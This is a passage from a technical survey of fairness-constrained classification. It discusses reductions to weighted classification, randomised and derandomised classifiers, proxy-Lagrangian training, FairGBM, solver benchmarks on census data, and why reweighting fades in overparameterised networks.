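where |A| is the number of groups. With B = 10, ν = 0.1 and two groups, this is about 257,000 rounds. Even then, the guarantee is weak: the error may be 20 points above the best possible, and the violation 12 points above the limit. To bring both down to about 1 point, you could set B = 100 and ν = 0.005, but the bound would then be about ten billion rounds. The number of groups matters much less, and going from two to 100 only slightly more than triples the bound.

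In practice the algorithm runs for far fewer rounds, and both Fairlearn and AIF360 stop after 50 by default. According to Fairlearn's documentation, the most that either side could still gain by changing its strategy then replaces ν in the guarantee on error, and the violation is at most twice the sum of ε and that gain. An analyst can therefore check how close a particular run came to the equilibrium without relying on the worst-case bound. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that retraining can take a lot of computation with large datasets or complex models. The later comparison with group-specific thresholds gives training times for census data.

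### Experiments on four datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction on the census income data, the Dutch census, COMPAS (7,918 people) and the bar exam results of 20,649 law students. The groups were men and women in the two census datasets, and black and white people in the other two. Another version of the income data had four groups, defined by sex and race. The researchers trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on 75% of each dataset, with limits from 0.1 to 10 points, and compared the reduction with reweighing, relabelling and group-specific thresholds. Every method could use the group as a feature, because group-specific thresholds need it.

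On test data, the reduction generally matched or beat the other methods at the same level of violation. Reweighing gave classifiers on the Pareto frontier, but often with substantial disparity left. Reweighing uses one fixed point on the grid, which fits this result. An exact learner finds an efficient classifier for the surcharges at any such point, but reweighing never adjusts them when a gap remains. Relabelling often gave classifiers off the frontier. Thresholds left disparities statistically indistinguishable from zero, though sometimes with a higher error than the reduction had at a similar disparity.

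Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. They lost the most accuracy on the Dutch census, at least in relative terms. Grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but on test data it did almost as well as the full algorithm.

Reweighing and relabelling lack an adjustable setting, so Agarwal and colleagues also added one that scales each method's changes from none to the usual amount. The reduction still matched or beat both methods.

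### Learners that don't minimise weighted error

The theorems assume that the learner always finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which few learners do. Weighted logistic regression minimises log loss, a surrogate for error, and gradient boosting builds its trees greedily, so the theorems don't cover the experiments above. The good results in those experiments suggest that the method tolerates some inexactness, but don't show how much.

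The stopping rule relies on the same assumption. It estimates how much the learner could still gain by training one more classifier, and the estimate is too low if that classifier isn't the best available. The algorithm may then stop and report an equilibrium it hasn't reached.

*The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) studies fair training with privacy guarantees. It analyses a more realistic learner that only has to come within τ · ‖w‖ of the lowest weighted loss, where w is the list of weights on the groups' losses and τ is a tolerance. In Agarwal and colleagues' proof, this gap would add to ν. But the permitted gap grows with the weights, which are largest when a constraint is hard to meet or a group is small.

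In the example, the exact learner's decisions stay the same for every surcharge below 1, then change for five applicants at once. A log-loss learner such as logistic regression may have an advantage here, because its scores change gradually with the surcharge, so it can produce classifiers between these extremes.

### Decisions by lottery

In the 60/40 mixture, applicants 2 and 4 have a 60% chance of acceptance, and applicants 6, 7 and 9 have a 40% chance. Applicants 6 and 9 have identical records, but if the employer draws a classifier separately for each, they get different decisions 48% of the time. Fairlearn's predictions work this way, so repeating a prediction for the same person may give a different result. Fixing the random seed makes a run reproducible, but two people with identical records can still get different decisions.

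Randomisation can improve accuracy under a fairness constraint. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example that amounts to eight people. Four belong to group A and share the same features, and three of them are suitable. Two members of group D also have these features, and one is suitable. The other two members of group D have different features, and both are unsuitable. A deterministic rule can't divide people with identical features, so it must select all or none of group A. It therefore satisfies demographic parity only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, and makes four errors either way. A randomised rule can accept each member of group A with a probability of one half, accept the first two members of group D and reject the others. It selects half of each group and makes three errors on average. Without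 a fairness constraint, randomisation never improves on the best deterministic classifier.

People disagree about whether a lottery is itself unfair. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning*, argue that a fair allocation of scarce goods often requires randomness, because many people may deserve a job or a medicine and it is often unclear who deserves it most. Their argument supports a lottery among people with similar claims, but the reduction doesn't base the chances on people's claims. It gives applicant 7 a 40% chance because this makes the two groups' rates equal. The 40% doesn't estimate her suitability, so an employer shouldn't use it to rank applicants. Defrance and colleagues cite evidence that methods designed for yes-or-no predictions do worse on scores than methods designed for scores.

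### Making the result deterministic

Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, give practical reasons to avoid randomised classifiers. They are harder to test and debug, and people who can try repeatedly can exploit them. If a spam filter has a 99% chance of catching each copy of a message, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect some to get through.

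The standard remedy is thresholding, which accepts everyone whose chance of acceptance is above 50%. For the ten applicants, this accepts numbers 2 and 4 and rejects numbers 6, 7 and 9, which restores the employer's rule and its 40-point gap. Cotter and colleagues prove that thresholding changes any group's rate by at most the average of min(f, 1 − f) over the group, where f is a person's chance of acceptance. In the example this bound is 16 points for men and 24 for women, and the selection rates change by exactly that much.

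Hashing keeps the rates closer to those of the mixture. A hash function turns each person's features into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same features, and the classifier accepts the person if f is at least that number. In a large group with varied features, the classifier accepts about 40% of the people for whom f is 0.4. People with the same features always get the same decision, so the approximation is poor if many people share the same features.

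Cotter and colleagues compared thresholding and hashing on six datasets, using mixtures of three to five linear classifiers from a different solver. The mixtures were meant to match true-positive rates between a protected group and the whole population at four false-positive rates. Thresholding did poorly on three of the datasets. On test data for law students, it changed the fairness measure by up to 11 points, compared with 3 for hashing.

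However, hashing can treat nearly identical people very differently. A spammer who adds a space gets a new number, and so does an applicant whose income changes by a dollar. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves that in the worst case two similar people get different decisions almost half the time, about as often as if each decision were a coin toss. The simplest alternative is to draw one number r for everybody and accept those with f ≥ r. On average, this treats similar people as similarly as the mixture does, but the selection rates depend heavily on r. For the ten applicants, an r up to 0.4 gives a 20-point gap in favour of women, an r between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a 40-point gap in favour of men, and a higher r gives no gap.

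Wu and colleagues propose a compromise in which similar people usually share a random number and dissimilar people usually don't. This keeps the overall rates close to the mixture's with only a modest loss of consistency between similar people. The analyst must supply a measure of similarity that suits the method. Cotter and colleagues' version divides people into clusters and assigns parts of each cluster to the different classifiers in proportion to their probabilities. On the true-positive task, it matched the mixture about as well as hashing did and needed fewer divisions between people.

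### Outcomes that depend on the random seed

Removing the lottery doesn't remove all arbitrariness, because training often involves random choices. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained ten ordinary models with different random seeds and applied the reduction and other fairness methods to each. One test used 50,000 candidates for Brazil's college entrance exam. The corrected models they examined had an equalized-odds gap (the average of its two differences) of 4 points instead of 28, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But the reduction made scores vary less between seeds for about half the candidates and much more for the other half, which accuracy and the fairness gap don't measure.

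Long and colleagues show that a fairness constraint can create disagreement between equally accurate classifiers, even though it rules some classifiers out. In their artificial example with one feature, the single most accurate threshold is 0. Its equalized-odds gap is 15 points, so a limit of 10 excludes it. The best remaining thresholds are one on each side of 0, equally accurate and equally fair. People who fall between them get a different decision depending on which one training finds.

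To remedy this, Long and colleagues average the scores of several corrected models and apply the threshold to the average. With 30 models, the scores on the Brazilian data were about as stable as before the correction, and the gap remained small. They have no proof that the average will meet the fairness limit, and the example of the ten applicants shows how a threshold can undo the correction. The method also takes considerable computation, since 30 runs of 50 rounds each mean training 1,500 classifiers, not counting those the stopping rule needs.

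Even without a fairness method, similarly accurate models give some people different predictions. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) calculates how often a person's prediction changes among models of nearly equal accuracy, using the German credit and census income datasets and a health dataset. The average chance of a change differed between protected groups and others, which suggests that some groups are more exposed to arbitrary decisions.

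### Definitions that the reduction excludes

The reduction can only use averages over groups that the analyst can identify before training, such as women with a positive label. This rules out predictive parity, which is computed only over accepted people, and calibration, which compares people with the same score, because membership in those groups depends on the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues exclude both measures. They count treatment equality as covered, but its denominator also depends on the predictions, so it seems to need the same kind of extension as predictive parity.

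For yes-or-no predictions, Fairlearn's *Mitigations* lists demographic parity, equalized odds, and equal true-positive, false-positive or error rates. It also warns that a guarantee about one of these measures doesn't make the results fair. (Regression and very large numbers of subgroups need other versions of the reduction, which a later section covers.)

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, extend constrained training to predictive parity. They allow any rate that is a ratio of two linear expressions in the predictions. For predictive parity, let S_a be the share of group a that is both accepted and suitable, and N_a the share that is accepted. Requiring the ratio S_a / N_a to lie between two fixed numbers l and u is the same as requiring

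S_a − l · N_a ≥ 0 and S_a − u · N_a ≤ 0

and both conditions are linear. Suppose an analyst wants the lower group's ratio to be at least 80% of the higher group's. The analyst can solve the problem with both ratios between 50% and 62.5%, then between 60% and 75%, and so on, and keep the most accurate solution. Celis and colleagues prove that their algorithm is approximately optimal, and in tests on the census income, German credit and COMPAS data it achieved near-perfect fairness on several measures, often with little loss of accuracy.

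Celis and colleagues prove their guarantee for an algorithm that optimises over all possible classifiers and can look up any probability it needs. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate these probabilities from data, and the result depends on how good the estimates are. Agarwal and colleagues' method needs no such estimates and can keep to a chosen model class, such as small decision trees. The two ideas could be combined, because each pair of inequalities above has the linear form that the reduction accepts. The combination would still not handle calibration, because calibration is not among the eleven rates that Celis and colleagues list.

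## Lagrangian training by gradient descent

The reduction trains a complete classifier in every round before it adjusts the multipliers, which is slow when one neural network takes hours to train. Gradient descent allows a faster version of the same game, in which the multipliers change after each small step of the model, so a single training run may be enough.

### Updating the model and the multipliers together

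Training usually starts with λ = 0 and then repeats two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η₁ · (gap − ε))

θ ← θ − η₂ · gradient of (loss + λ · gap)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. Suppose the limit ε is 2 points and η₁ is 0.5. A gap of 12 points raises λ by 0.05 in one step, and a gap of 1 point lowers it by 0.005. The multiplier accumulates past violations and stops changing only when the gap equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the gap is below the limit. A limit on the absolute gap needs two multipliers, one for each direction.

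The extra work per step is small. Ramirez and colleagues measured about 5% more training time than with a fixed penalty on a small classification task, and under 2% more on a larger one. They also point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that the model can't meet the constraint.

### Why training may never settle

The update for θ needs a surrogate for the selection rate, which has no useful gradient. A second problem remains even when every function is smooth.

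In the earlier problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, a coefficient below 1 gave x = π/2, which violates the limit, and one above 1 gave x = 0. The multiplier λ therefore rises until it passes 1, x jumps to 0, and λ falls again. No combination of x and λ is stable, so x swings between the two ends of its range instead of settling at the solution, π/6.

A random choice between the two ends is stable. If x is 0 half the time and π/2 the other half, sin x averages 0.5, which meets the limit, and cos x averages 0.5, which is lower than the 0.87 at π/6. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, give a similar example in two dimensions and prove that, under general conditions, a stable randomised solution exists and needs at most m + 1 models for m constraints. For a classifier, this means deciding by lottery, which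 has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

The swings also occur on real data. In their longer study, Cotter and colleagues plotted error and constraint violation during training on COMPAS, and both oscillated. Keeping the final model is therefore risky. On four of their seven datasets, it did worse on test data than the best model saved during training, and on the other three it did about as well.

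### The proxy-Lagrangian

An analyst could put a surrogate into both updates, but the multipliers would then respond to the surrogate gap whatever the real gap was. Cotter and colleagues noticed that the multiplier update needs only the value of the gap and never its gradient. Their proxy-Lagrangian therefore uses the surrogate to move the model and the true rates to move the multipliers:

model: minimise λ₀ · loss + Σ λ_k · s_k

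multipliers: maximise Σ λ_k · v_k

Here v_k is the real violation of constraint k (the gap minus the limit), and s_k is a smooth upper bound on it, for example one built from hinge functions. The weights λ₀, λ₁, … are nonnegative and add up to 1, so a violated constraint takes weight away from the loss. Even if s_k overestimates the violation, the constraint's weight falls once the real gap is within the limit.

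The experiment used linear models on the census income data. The true-positive rate for each of four groups (women, men, black people and white people) had to be at least 95% of the rate for everyone. The table shows test results for the two groups that started below the limit. Both constrained classifiers are mixtures of three models.

| Training | Error | Women's rate, relative to everyone's | Black people's rate, relative to everyone's |
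|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate in both updates | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Surrogate in the model update only | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When both updates used the surrogate, training overcorrected, raising both groups' rates above the overall rate and adding 1.3 points of error. The proxy-Lagrangian did not reduce accuracy and ended almost exactly at the limit, meeting it in training and falling just short on test data.

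### What the guarantee covers

The method returns a randomised classifier that draws the model from each training step with a probability proportional to λ₀ at that step. Steps at which the constraints looked satisfied therefore count most. On the training data, Cotter and colleagues prove two bounds:

real violation ≤ r_λ / λ̄₀

loss ≤ lowest loss of any model that meets the surrogate limits + (r_θ + r_λ) / λ̄₀

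λ̄₀ is the average weight on the loss. The terms r_θ and r_λ measure how much the model and the multipliers could have gained over the whole run by choosing differently. With suitable step sizes, both shrink as 1/√T over T steps.

This holds if the loss and the surrogates are convex in the parameters, even if the true rates are not. Without convexity, the proof requires a solver that nearly minimises the model's objective at every step. The multipliers also need a special update that keeps "swap regret" low, meaning that no fixed rule for moving weight from one constraint to another would have done much better. Ordinary gradient descent on a neural network meets neither the convexity nor the solver condition, and Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that it has no guarantee.

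Even in the convex case, the bound on the loss can be vacuous. No model can satisfy hinge limits on both sides of a selection gap unless ε is at least 100 points (see the section on the covariance constraint). For demographic parity with hinge surrogates and a smaller ε, the bound therefore compares the result with an empty set of models. The bound on violations can also become very loose, because the proof keeps λ̄₀ away from zero only if some model meets the surrogate limits by a margin. The support for the method in this setting comes from experiments.

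Those experiments are mixed. Cotter and colleagues compared twelve versions of constrained training on three public datasets and four tasks from Google. On the training data, using the true rates for the multipliers generally gave a better combination of error and violation. On test data they call the comparison inconclusive. In a task on matching business records, with 16 constraints on different regions, the fully surrogate version had a test error of 25% and a worst violation of 3 points. With true rates and the simpler multiplier update, the error was 21% but the violation 8 points. (Without constraints, they were 15% and 24 points.)

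The special multiplier update made a clear difference on only one of the seven datasets. They recommend a simpler alternative, which updates the model using hinge functions and updates the multipliers with ordinary gradient steps on the true rates. The analyst saves models during training and keeps the best one. They also advise setting the limit slightly tighter than necessary, because constraints often hold less well on new data, as the next section discusses.

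### FairGBM: the same idea with boosted trees

Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one at a time. Each new tree is fitted to predict how each person's score should change to reduce the loss. A constraint therefore needs a gradient only with respect to the scores, not the tree's structure, which isn't differentiable.

Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, use this to put the proxy-Lagrangian inside LightGBM, a widely used boosting library. Each round has three steps:

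1. For every person, compute the gradient of the loss plus the surrogate gaps, each multiplied by its λ.
2. Fit a tree to the negative of these gradients and add it to the model.
3. Measure the real gaps and adjust the multipliers.

The surrogate for a positive prediction is log(1 + e^d), where d is the score, and for a negative prediction it is log(1 + e^(−d)). For equal opportunity, the surrogate for a wrongly rejected person therefore equals that person's ordinary log loss. With two groups, the constraint then scales up the gradients of suitable people in the group with the higher surrogate loss and scales down those of suitable people in the other group. In this case, FairGBM is a form of reweighting in which the weights change after every tree. If λ grows large enough, the weights of suitable people in the favoured group turn negative and push those people towards rejection, much as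 a surcharge above 1 changes labels in the reduction.

The surrogate gap can be far from the real one. If everyone in one group scores 0.1 and everyone in the other −0.1, the selection gap is 100 points but the surrogate gap is only 0.1, or 10 points. The multiplier keeps rising because it follows the real gap. The example also shows that the surrogate gap is not an upper bound on the real gap, and it is not convex either, because it subtracts one convex function from another. Cruz and colleagues cite the proxy-Lagrangian guarantee for a randomised version of their classifier, but the guarantee's conditions don't hold for these surrogates.

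A randomised version needs no extra memory, because the model after round t is the first t trees. Cruz and colleagues note that the final model alone often does about as well.

"FairGBM: Gradient Boosting with Fairness Constraints" compares methods on 1.6 million US census records, predicting whether income exceeds $50,000, with equal opportunity for men and women as the fairness criterion. Each method could train 100 models. On a scale where 100% is parity, FairGBM scored 99.3% on test data, the reduction 93.8% and ordinary LightGBM 74.6%, with accuracies between 81.1% and 81.7%. Training took 9.9 hours in total for FairGBM, 99.4 for the reduction and 4.6 for LightGBM. The reduction had only ten rounds per run, a fifth of Fairlearn's default, so it may not have been near its equilibrium.

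FairGBM also returns a score, which was necessary in a test on more than 500,000 bank account applications, 1% of them fraudulent. The model could block at most 5% of legitimate applicants, and the aim was to block them equally often across age groups. FairGBM caught 65.9% of the fraud and its fairness was 87.5%, while LightGBM caught 61.1% and its fairness was 66.6%. The reduction couldn't be included because it outputs only yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust to the 5% limit.

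### Damping and other solvers

An augmented Lagrangian adds the square of the violation to the objective:

loss + λ · v + (ρ/2) · v², where v = gap − ε

The squared term can remove the oscillation. In the cosine problem, the solution x = π/6 becomes a local minimum once ρ exceeds about 1.54, so training can converge there. Ramirez and colleagues get the same effect by making the multiplier update depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated total, a technique called PI control. Both methods add a coefficient that the analyst has to choose.

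A smoothed version adds (μ/2) · ‖θ − z‖², where z is a copy of the parameters θ that lags behind them. This term keeps each step close to recent parameter values.

The switching subgradient method, which uses no multipliers, estimates the constraint violation from a batch of data at each step. If the estimate is within a small tolerance, the step reduces the loss, and otherwise it reduces the violation. Stochastic Ghost replaces the loss and constraints with linear approximations around the current parameters and solves a small optimisation problem to find the next step. It combines solutions from several batches, one of random size, to cancel the bias that sampling would introduce.

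Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) present *Cooper*, an open-source PyTorch library that includes plain multiplier updates, the augmented Lagrangian, PI control and the proxy-Lagrangian, so an analyst doesn't have to program all of these. They developed it after researchers had largely moved away from TensorFlow, whose equivalent library is no longer actively maintained. They recommend using a specialised solver where one exists, and that advice would apply to the convex covariance constraint.

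### A benchmark on census data

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compared these solvers on small neural networks. The first task was to predict whether each of 17,917 people in Oklahoma had an income above $50,000. The two groups were white people, 30.8% of whom had incomes above that level, and non-white people, 20.7% of whom did. The network had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and did not use race as a feature.

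The constraint capped the difference between the two groups' average losses at 0.005. The baselines were plain training and training with a fairret penalty on the difference in accuracy. The table shows test-set averages over ten runs, and lower is better in every column. The selection-rate measure is the average distance of the groups' selection rates from their mean. The error-rate measure is the average of the same distance for true-positive rates and for false-positive rates.

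| Method | Selection-rate measure | Error-rate measure | Share of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.209 |
| Fairret penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.211 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.244 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.223 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.239 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.212 |

The smoothed augmented Lagrangian reduced the selection-rate measure from 0.098 to 0.083, while error rose from 0.209 to 0.223. The standard deviation of the selection-rate measure was about 0.005 for both methods, so the improvement is modest but larger than the variation between runs. The unsmoothed version reduced the measure much further, to 0.058, but its error was 0.244. That is a large increase, given that predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong for between 21% and 31% of people. The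 unsmoothed version also worsened a third measure, which compares how often predictions are right in each group, from 0.061 with plain training to 0.221.

Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. On the two measures of selection and error, though, neither beats the penalty outright, because plain training, the penalty and both augmented Lagrangians are all on the Pareto frontier.

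The switching method met its constraint best in training, but its selection-rate measure of 0.103 was no better than plain training's. The constraint was on losses, and equal losses do not imply equal selection rates. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of acceptance to each of the six applicants the employer accepted in the first section's table, and a 10% chance to the other four. Every applicant's log loss is then 0.105, so the average loss is the same for men and women, but the model selects 80% of the men and 40% of the women.

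A model can also equalise losses by becoming less confident. A prediction of 50% has a log loss of 0.69 whatever the true label, so moving everyone towards 50% brings the groups' losses together. But somebody whose predicted chance falls from 70% to 55% is still above the threshold. This probably happened with the switching method. Its predictions clustered in the middle of the range, and its validation loss was 0.567, compared with 0.406 for plain training. On the test set, the distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions shrank from 0.183 to 0.018, but their selection rates came no closer.

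The second task used income data for Virginia, with five groups defined by marital status. Each group's average loss had to stay within 0.05 of the mean across groups. Plain training exceeded the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Penalising each group's difference from the mean, with a tuned coefficient of 0.4, met all five limits in training but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test set. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian, the switching method and Stochastic Ghost reduced the loss while keeping to the limits. Overall, Kliachkin and colleagues judged the penalty and the three constrained methods comparable.

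They also reviewed the theory and found no algorithm with guarantees when the loss and constraints are non-convex, non-smooth and estimated from samples. The proof for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian covers only linear constraints. The proof for Stochastic Ghost requires smooth functions, which rules out networks with the usual non-smooth activations, such as ReLU.

*Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2020) proves a guarantee for a special case. If a two-layer network is wide enough, projected gradient descent comes close to the best feasible solution. Like the proxy-Lagrangian, the method uses surrogates only to update the model. Training changes only the first layer and keeps its weights within a fixed distance of their random starting values, where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model. Layers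 of 64 and 32 units are far narrower than the networks this guarantee covers.

### Constraints or penalties?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is the wrong default whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. One of their reasons is that no coefficient solves the cosine problem. The same thing can happen with the three models on the ten applicants' Pareto frontier, which have errors of 0%, 10% and 20% and gaps of 40, 20 and 0 points. If an analyst minimises error + c · gap, any c below 0.5 selects the first model and any c above 0.5 selects the third. The middle model wins only in a three-way tie at exactly 0.5, but a limit of 20 points selects it directly. (A plain multiplier would swing between the first and third models, so a solver would need damping to benefit.)

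Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties are slow to tune, because each attempt takes a full training run. A search over penalty coefficients took seven runs to train a network with at least half of its parameters at zero, while a constrained method can do it in one. In another test, they required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 gave averages within a percentage point of the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest penalty that met the requirement.

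They concede that a finer search might well find a coefficient that works, probably between 1 and 2.15. The test therefore shows that a penalty takes more runs to tune, not that it fails. Unlike a poor step size, which makes training solve the right problem badly, a poor coefficient changes the problem being solved.

They also argue that an explicit limit improves accountability. An auditor can check whether a model meets a limit of 2 points, and anyone who relaxes the limit to 5 has to change the stated requirement. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

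The strongest objection to constrained training is that a tuned penalty often works about as well, and constrained solvers have their own difficulties. Ramirez and colleagues accept that multipliers can oscillate or diverge, that small batches make them noisy, and that damping adds settings to tune. They answer that adequate results from a penalty don't justify softening a non-negotiable requirement, but they don't object to using penalties for preferences.

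In the Oklahoma tuning runs, validation loss was more sensitive to the fairret coefficient than to the settings of the augmented Lagrangian methods. Raising the coefficient from 2 to 3 increased the loss from 0.421 to 0.539, and a coefficient of 4 gave 0.676, close to the loss of a model that predicts 50% for everyone. The augmented Lagrangian methods stayed between 0.422 and 0.456 across twelve combinations of settings. But a penalty with a coefficient of 1 had a loss of 0.406 and an average violation of 0.010, compared with 0.447 and 0.007 for the settings that Kliachkin and colleagues chose for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian. The violations varied from run to run by about as much as their averages, so the penalty was at least competitive. They used a coefficient of 3 in the main comparison because they tuned the penalty to satisfy the constraint.

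The accountability argument also depends on what the limit applies to. An auditor could confirm that a model keeps the difference in losses below 0.005 and still know nothing about its selection rates. For a legal requirement such as the 80% rule, the limit has to be on selection rates, which the proxy-Lagrangian allows.

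## Neural networks that fit their training data perfectly

The section on reweighing showed that weights can't displace a rule that already fits every training label. Large neural networks often find such a rule because they are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training labels perfectly. Developers often keep training them after they do, because accuracy on new data can keep improving. Weights then slowly lose their effect, and penalties or constraints on error rates have no gap between groups left to reduce on the training data, although constraints on selection rates can stay active.

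### Why the weights fade

An overparameterised network can fit the same training labels in many ways, which differ in their predictions for new people. Weights could in principle influence which fit the network learns, but an example with two training applicants shows why this influence doesn't last. The suitable applicant has a feature value of 1 and a weight of 256, and the unsuitable applicant has a feature value of −1. The model is logistic regression, which accepts anyone with a score above zero.

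Let m be an applicant's margin, which is the score if the label is positive and minus the score if it is negative. When m is large, the log loss is almost exactly e^(−m), so the suitable applicant's weighted loss is

256 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln 256)) ≈ e^(−(m − 5.5))

The weight has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the suitable applicant's margin, so gradient descent makes that margin about 5.5 larger than the other one. Increasing both margins always reduces the loss further, so gradient descent keeps increasing them. The boundary lies at −5.5 divided by their sum, so it approaches 0 in the limit, where it would be without weights. It is at −0.5 when the margins add up to 11 and at −0.1 when they add up to 55.

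This limit is the maximum-margin boundary, which keeps the nearest training examples as far away as possible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights don't affect this boundary because a weight of 3 is equivalent to listing an example three times, and extra copies don't move the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal account that also covers neural networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

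Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already observed the effect in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 photographs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from an unweighted one. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of versions that differed only in their random seed. This comparison is rough, because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine seeds. Flipping 5% of the training labels made no difference, since the network could fit those too.

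L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect. The two-applicant example suggests why, since smaller parameters keep the margins from growing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't limit the margins and didn't help. Byrd and Lipton point out that the strength of the regularisation then determines how much the weights count, and that nobody knows how to choose it for that purpose.

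*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as in group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which keeps raising the weights of groups with high losses. For a linear model with squared loss, every gradient step adds some combination of the training examples' feature vectors to the parameters, whatever the weights. If those vectors are linearly independent, training can reach only one set of parameters that fits all the labels, so every weighting that achieves a perfect fit ends at the same model. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, so the result approximately holds for them too. With L2 regularisation, if the training loss falls below ε, the outputs differ from those of the unweighted network by an amount of order √ε. The regularisation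 therefore has to make the training fit noticeably worse before the weights can matter.

The theorems assume that training runs for a long time and that every weight stays positive. The second assumption can fail in the reduction to weighted classification, because a surcharge above 1 changes a person's training label.

### Memorising the exceptions

Larger networks can also make reweighting perform worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. They weighted the data so that blond men, blond women, other men and other women counted equally, and measured the error in the worst of these four groups. The equalized-odds gap can't exceed this error. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wide networks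 with no training error had a lower average error, but their worst-group error was above 60%.

Their explanation is easiest to see in their other image dataset, Waterbirds. It consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A network that classifies by the background has to memorise only the few birds on the wrong background, while one that classifies by the bird has to memorise every photograph in which the bird is hard to identify, which may be many more. Memorising takes larger parameters, and training favours small ones, so a large network uses the background. A small network can't memorise the exceptions, so the weights on the training examples push it towards using the bird.

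If this is right, removing examples from the large groups should help, because it leaves fewer hard cases to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut the groups to equal size, keeping 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small reweighted network. By the same logic, if a network is trained for long enough on data from the sampling methods of Kamiran and Calders, which duplicate some rows and drop others, only the dropping would have a lasting effect.

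### Stopping before a perfect fit

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared group DRO with ordinary training under three conditions: standard settings that allow a near-perfect fit, a much stronger L2 penalty, and early stopping after a few passes through the data. The table shows accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | Condition | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
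|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | strong L2 | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | strong L2 | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

Regularisation on its own lowered the worst group's accuracy. It helped only when combined with group DRO, because a network that can't fit every training example has to make some errors, and the weights then influence which ones. The standard Waterbirds result doesn't fit the theory, since group DRO gained 17 points there despite 100% training accuracy. Training may have ended before the weights had lost their effect.

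Early stopping also raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7% when BERT, a pretrained language model, was trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. A stronger L2 penalty did not help on this task. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmarks of real applications in which methods of this kind did not significantly improve on ordinary training, even with early stopping.

Another option is to change the loss, which still allows a perfect fit. Wang and colleagues replace the exponential tail of the log loss with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m. In the two-applicant example, training then minimises 256/m₁ + 1/m₂ for parameters of a given size. The suitable applicant's margin settles at 6.3 times the other applicant's (the cube root of 256), however large both become, and the boundary stays at −0.73. On CelebA and an imbalanced set of photographs, this loss beat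 the reweighted log loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) keeps the log loss but multiplies the scores inside it by a different factor for each group, which also changes the final boundary by giving the groups unequal margins.

### Penalties that switch off

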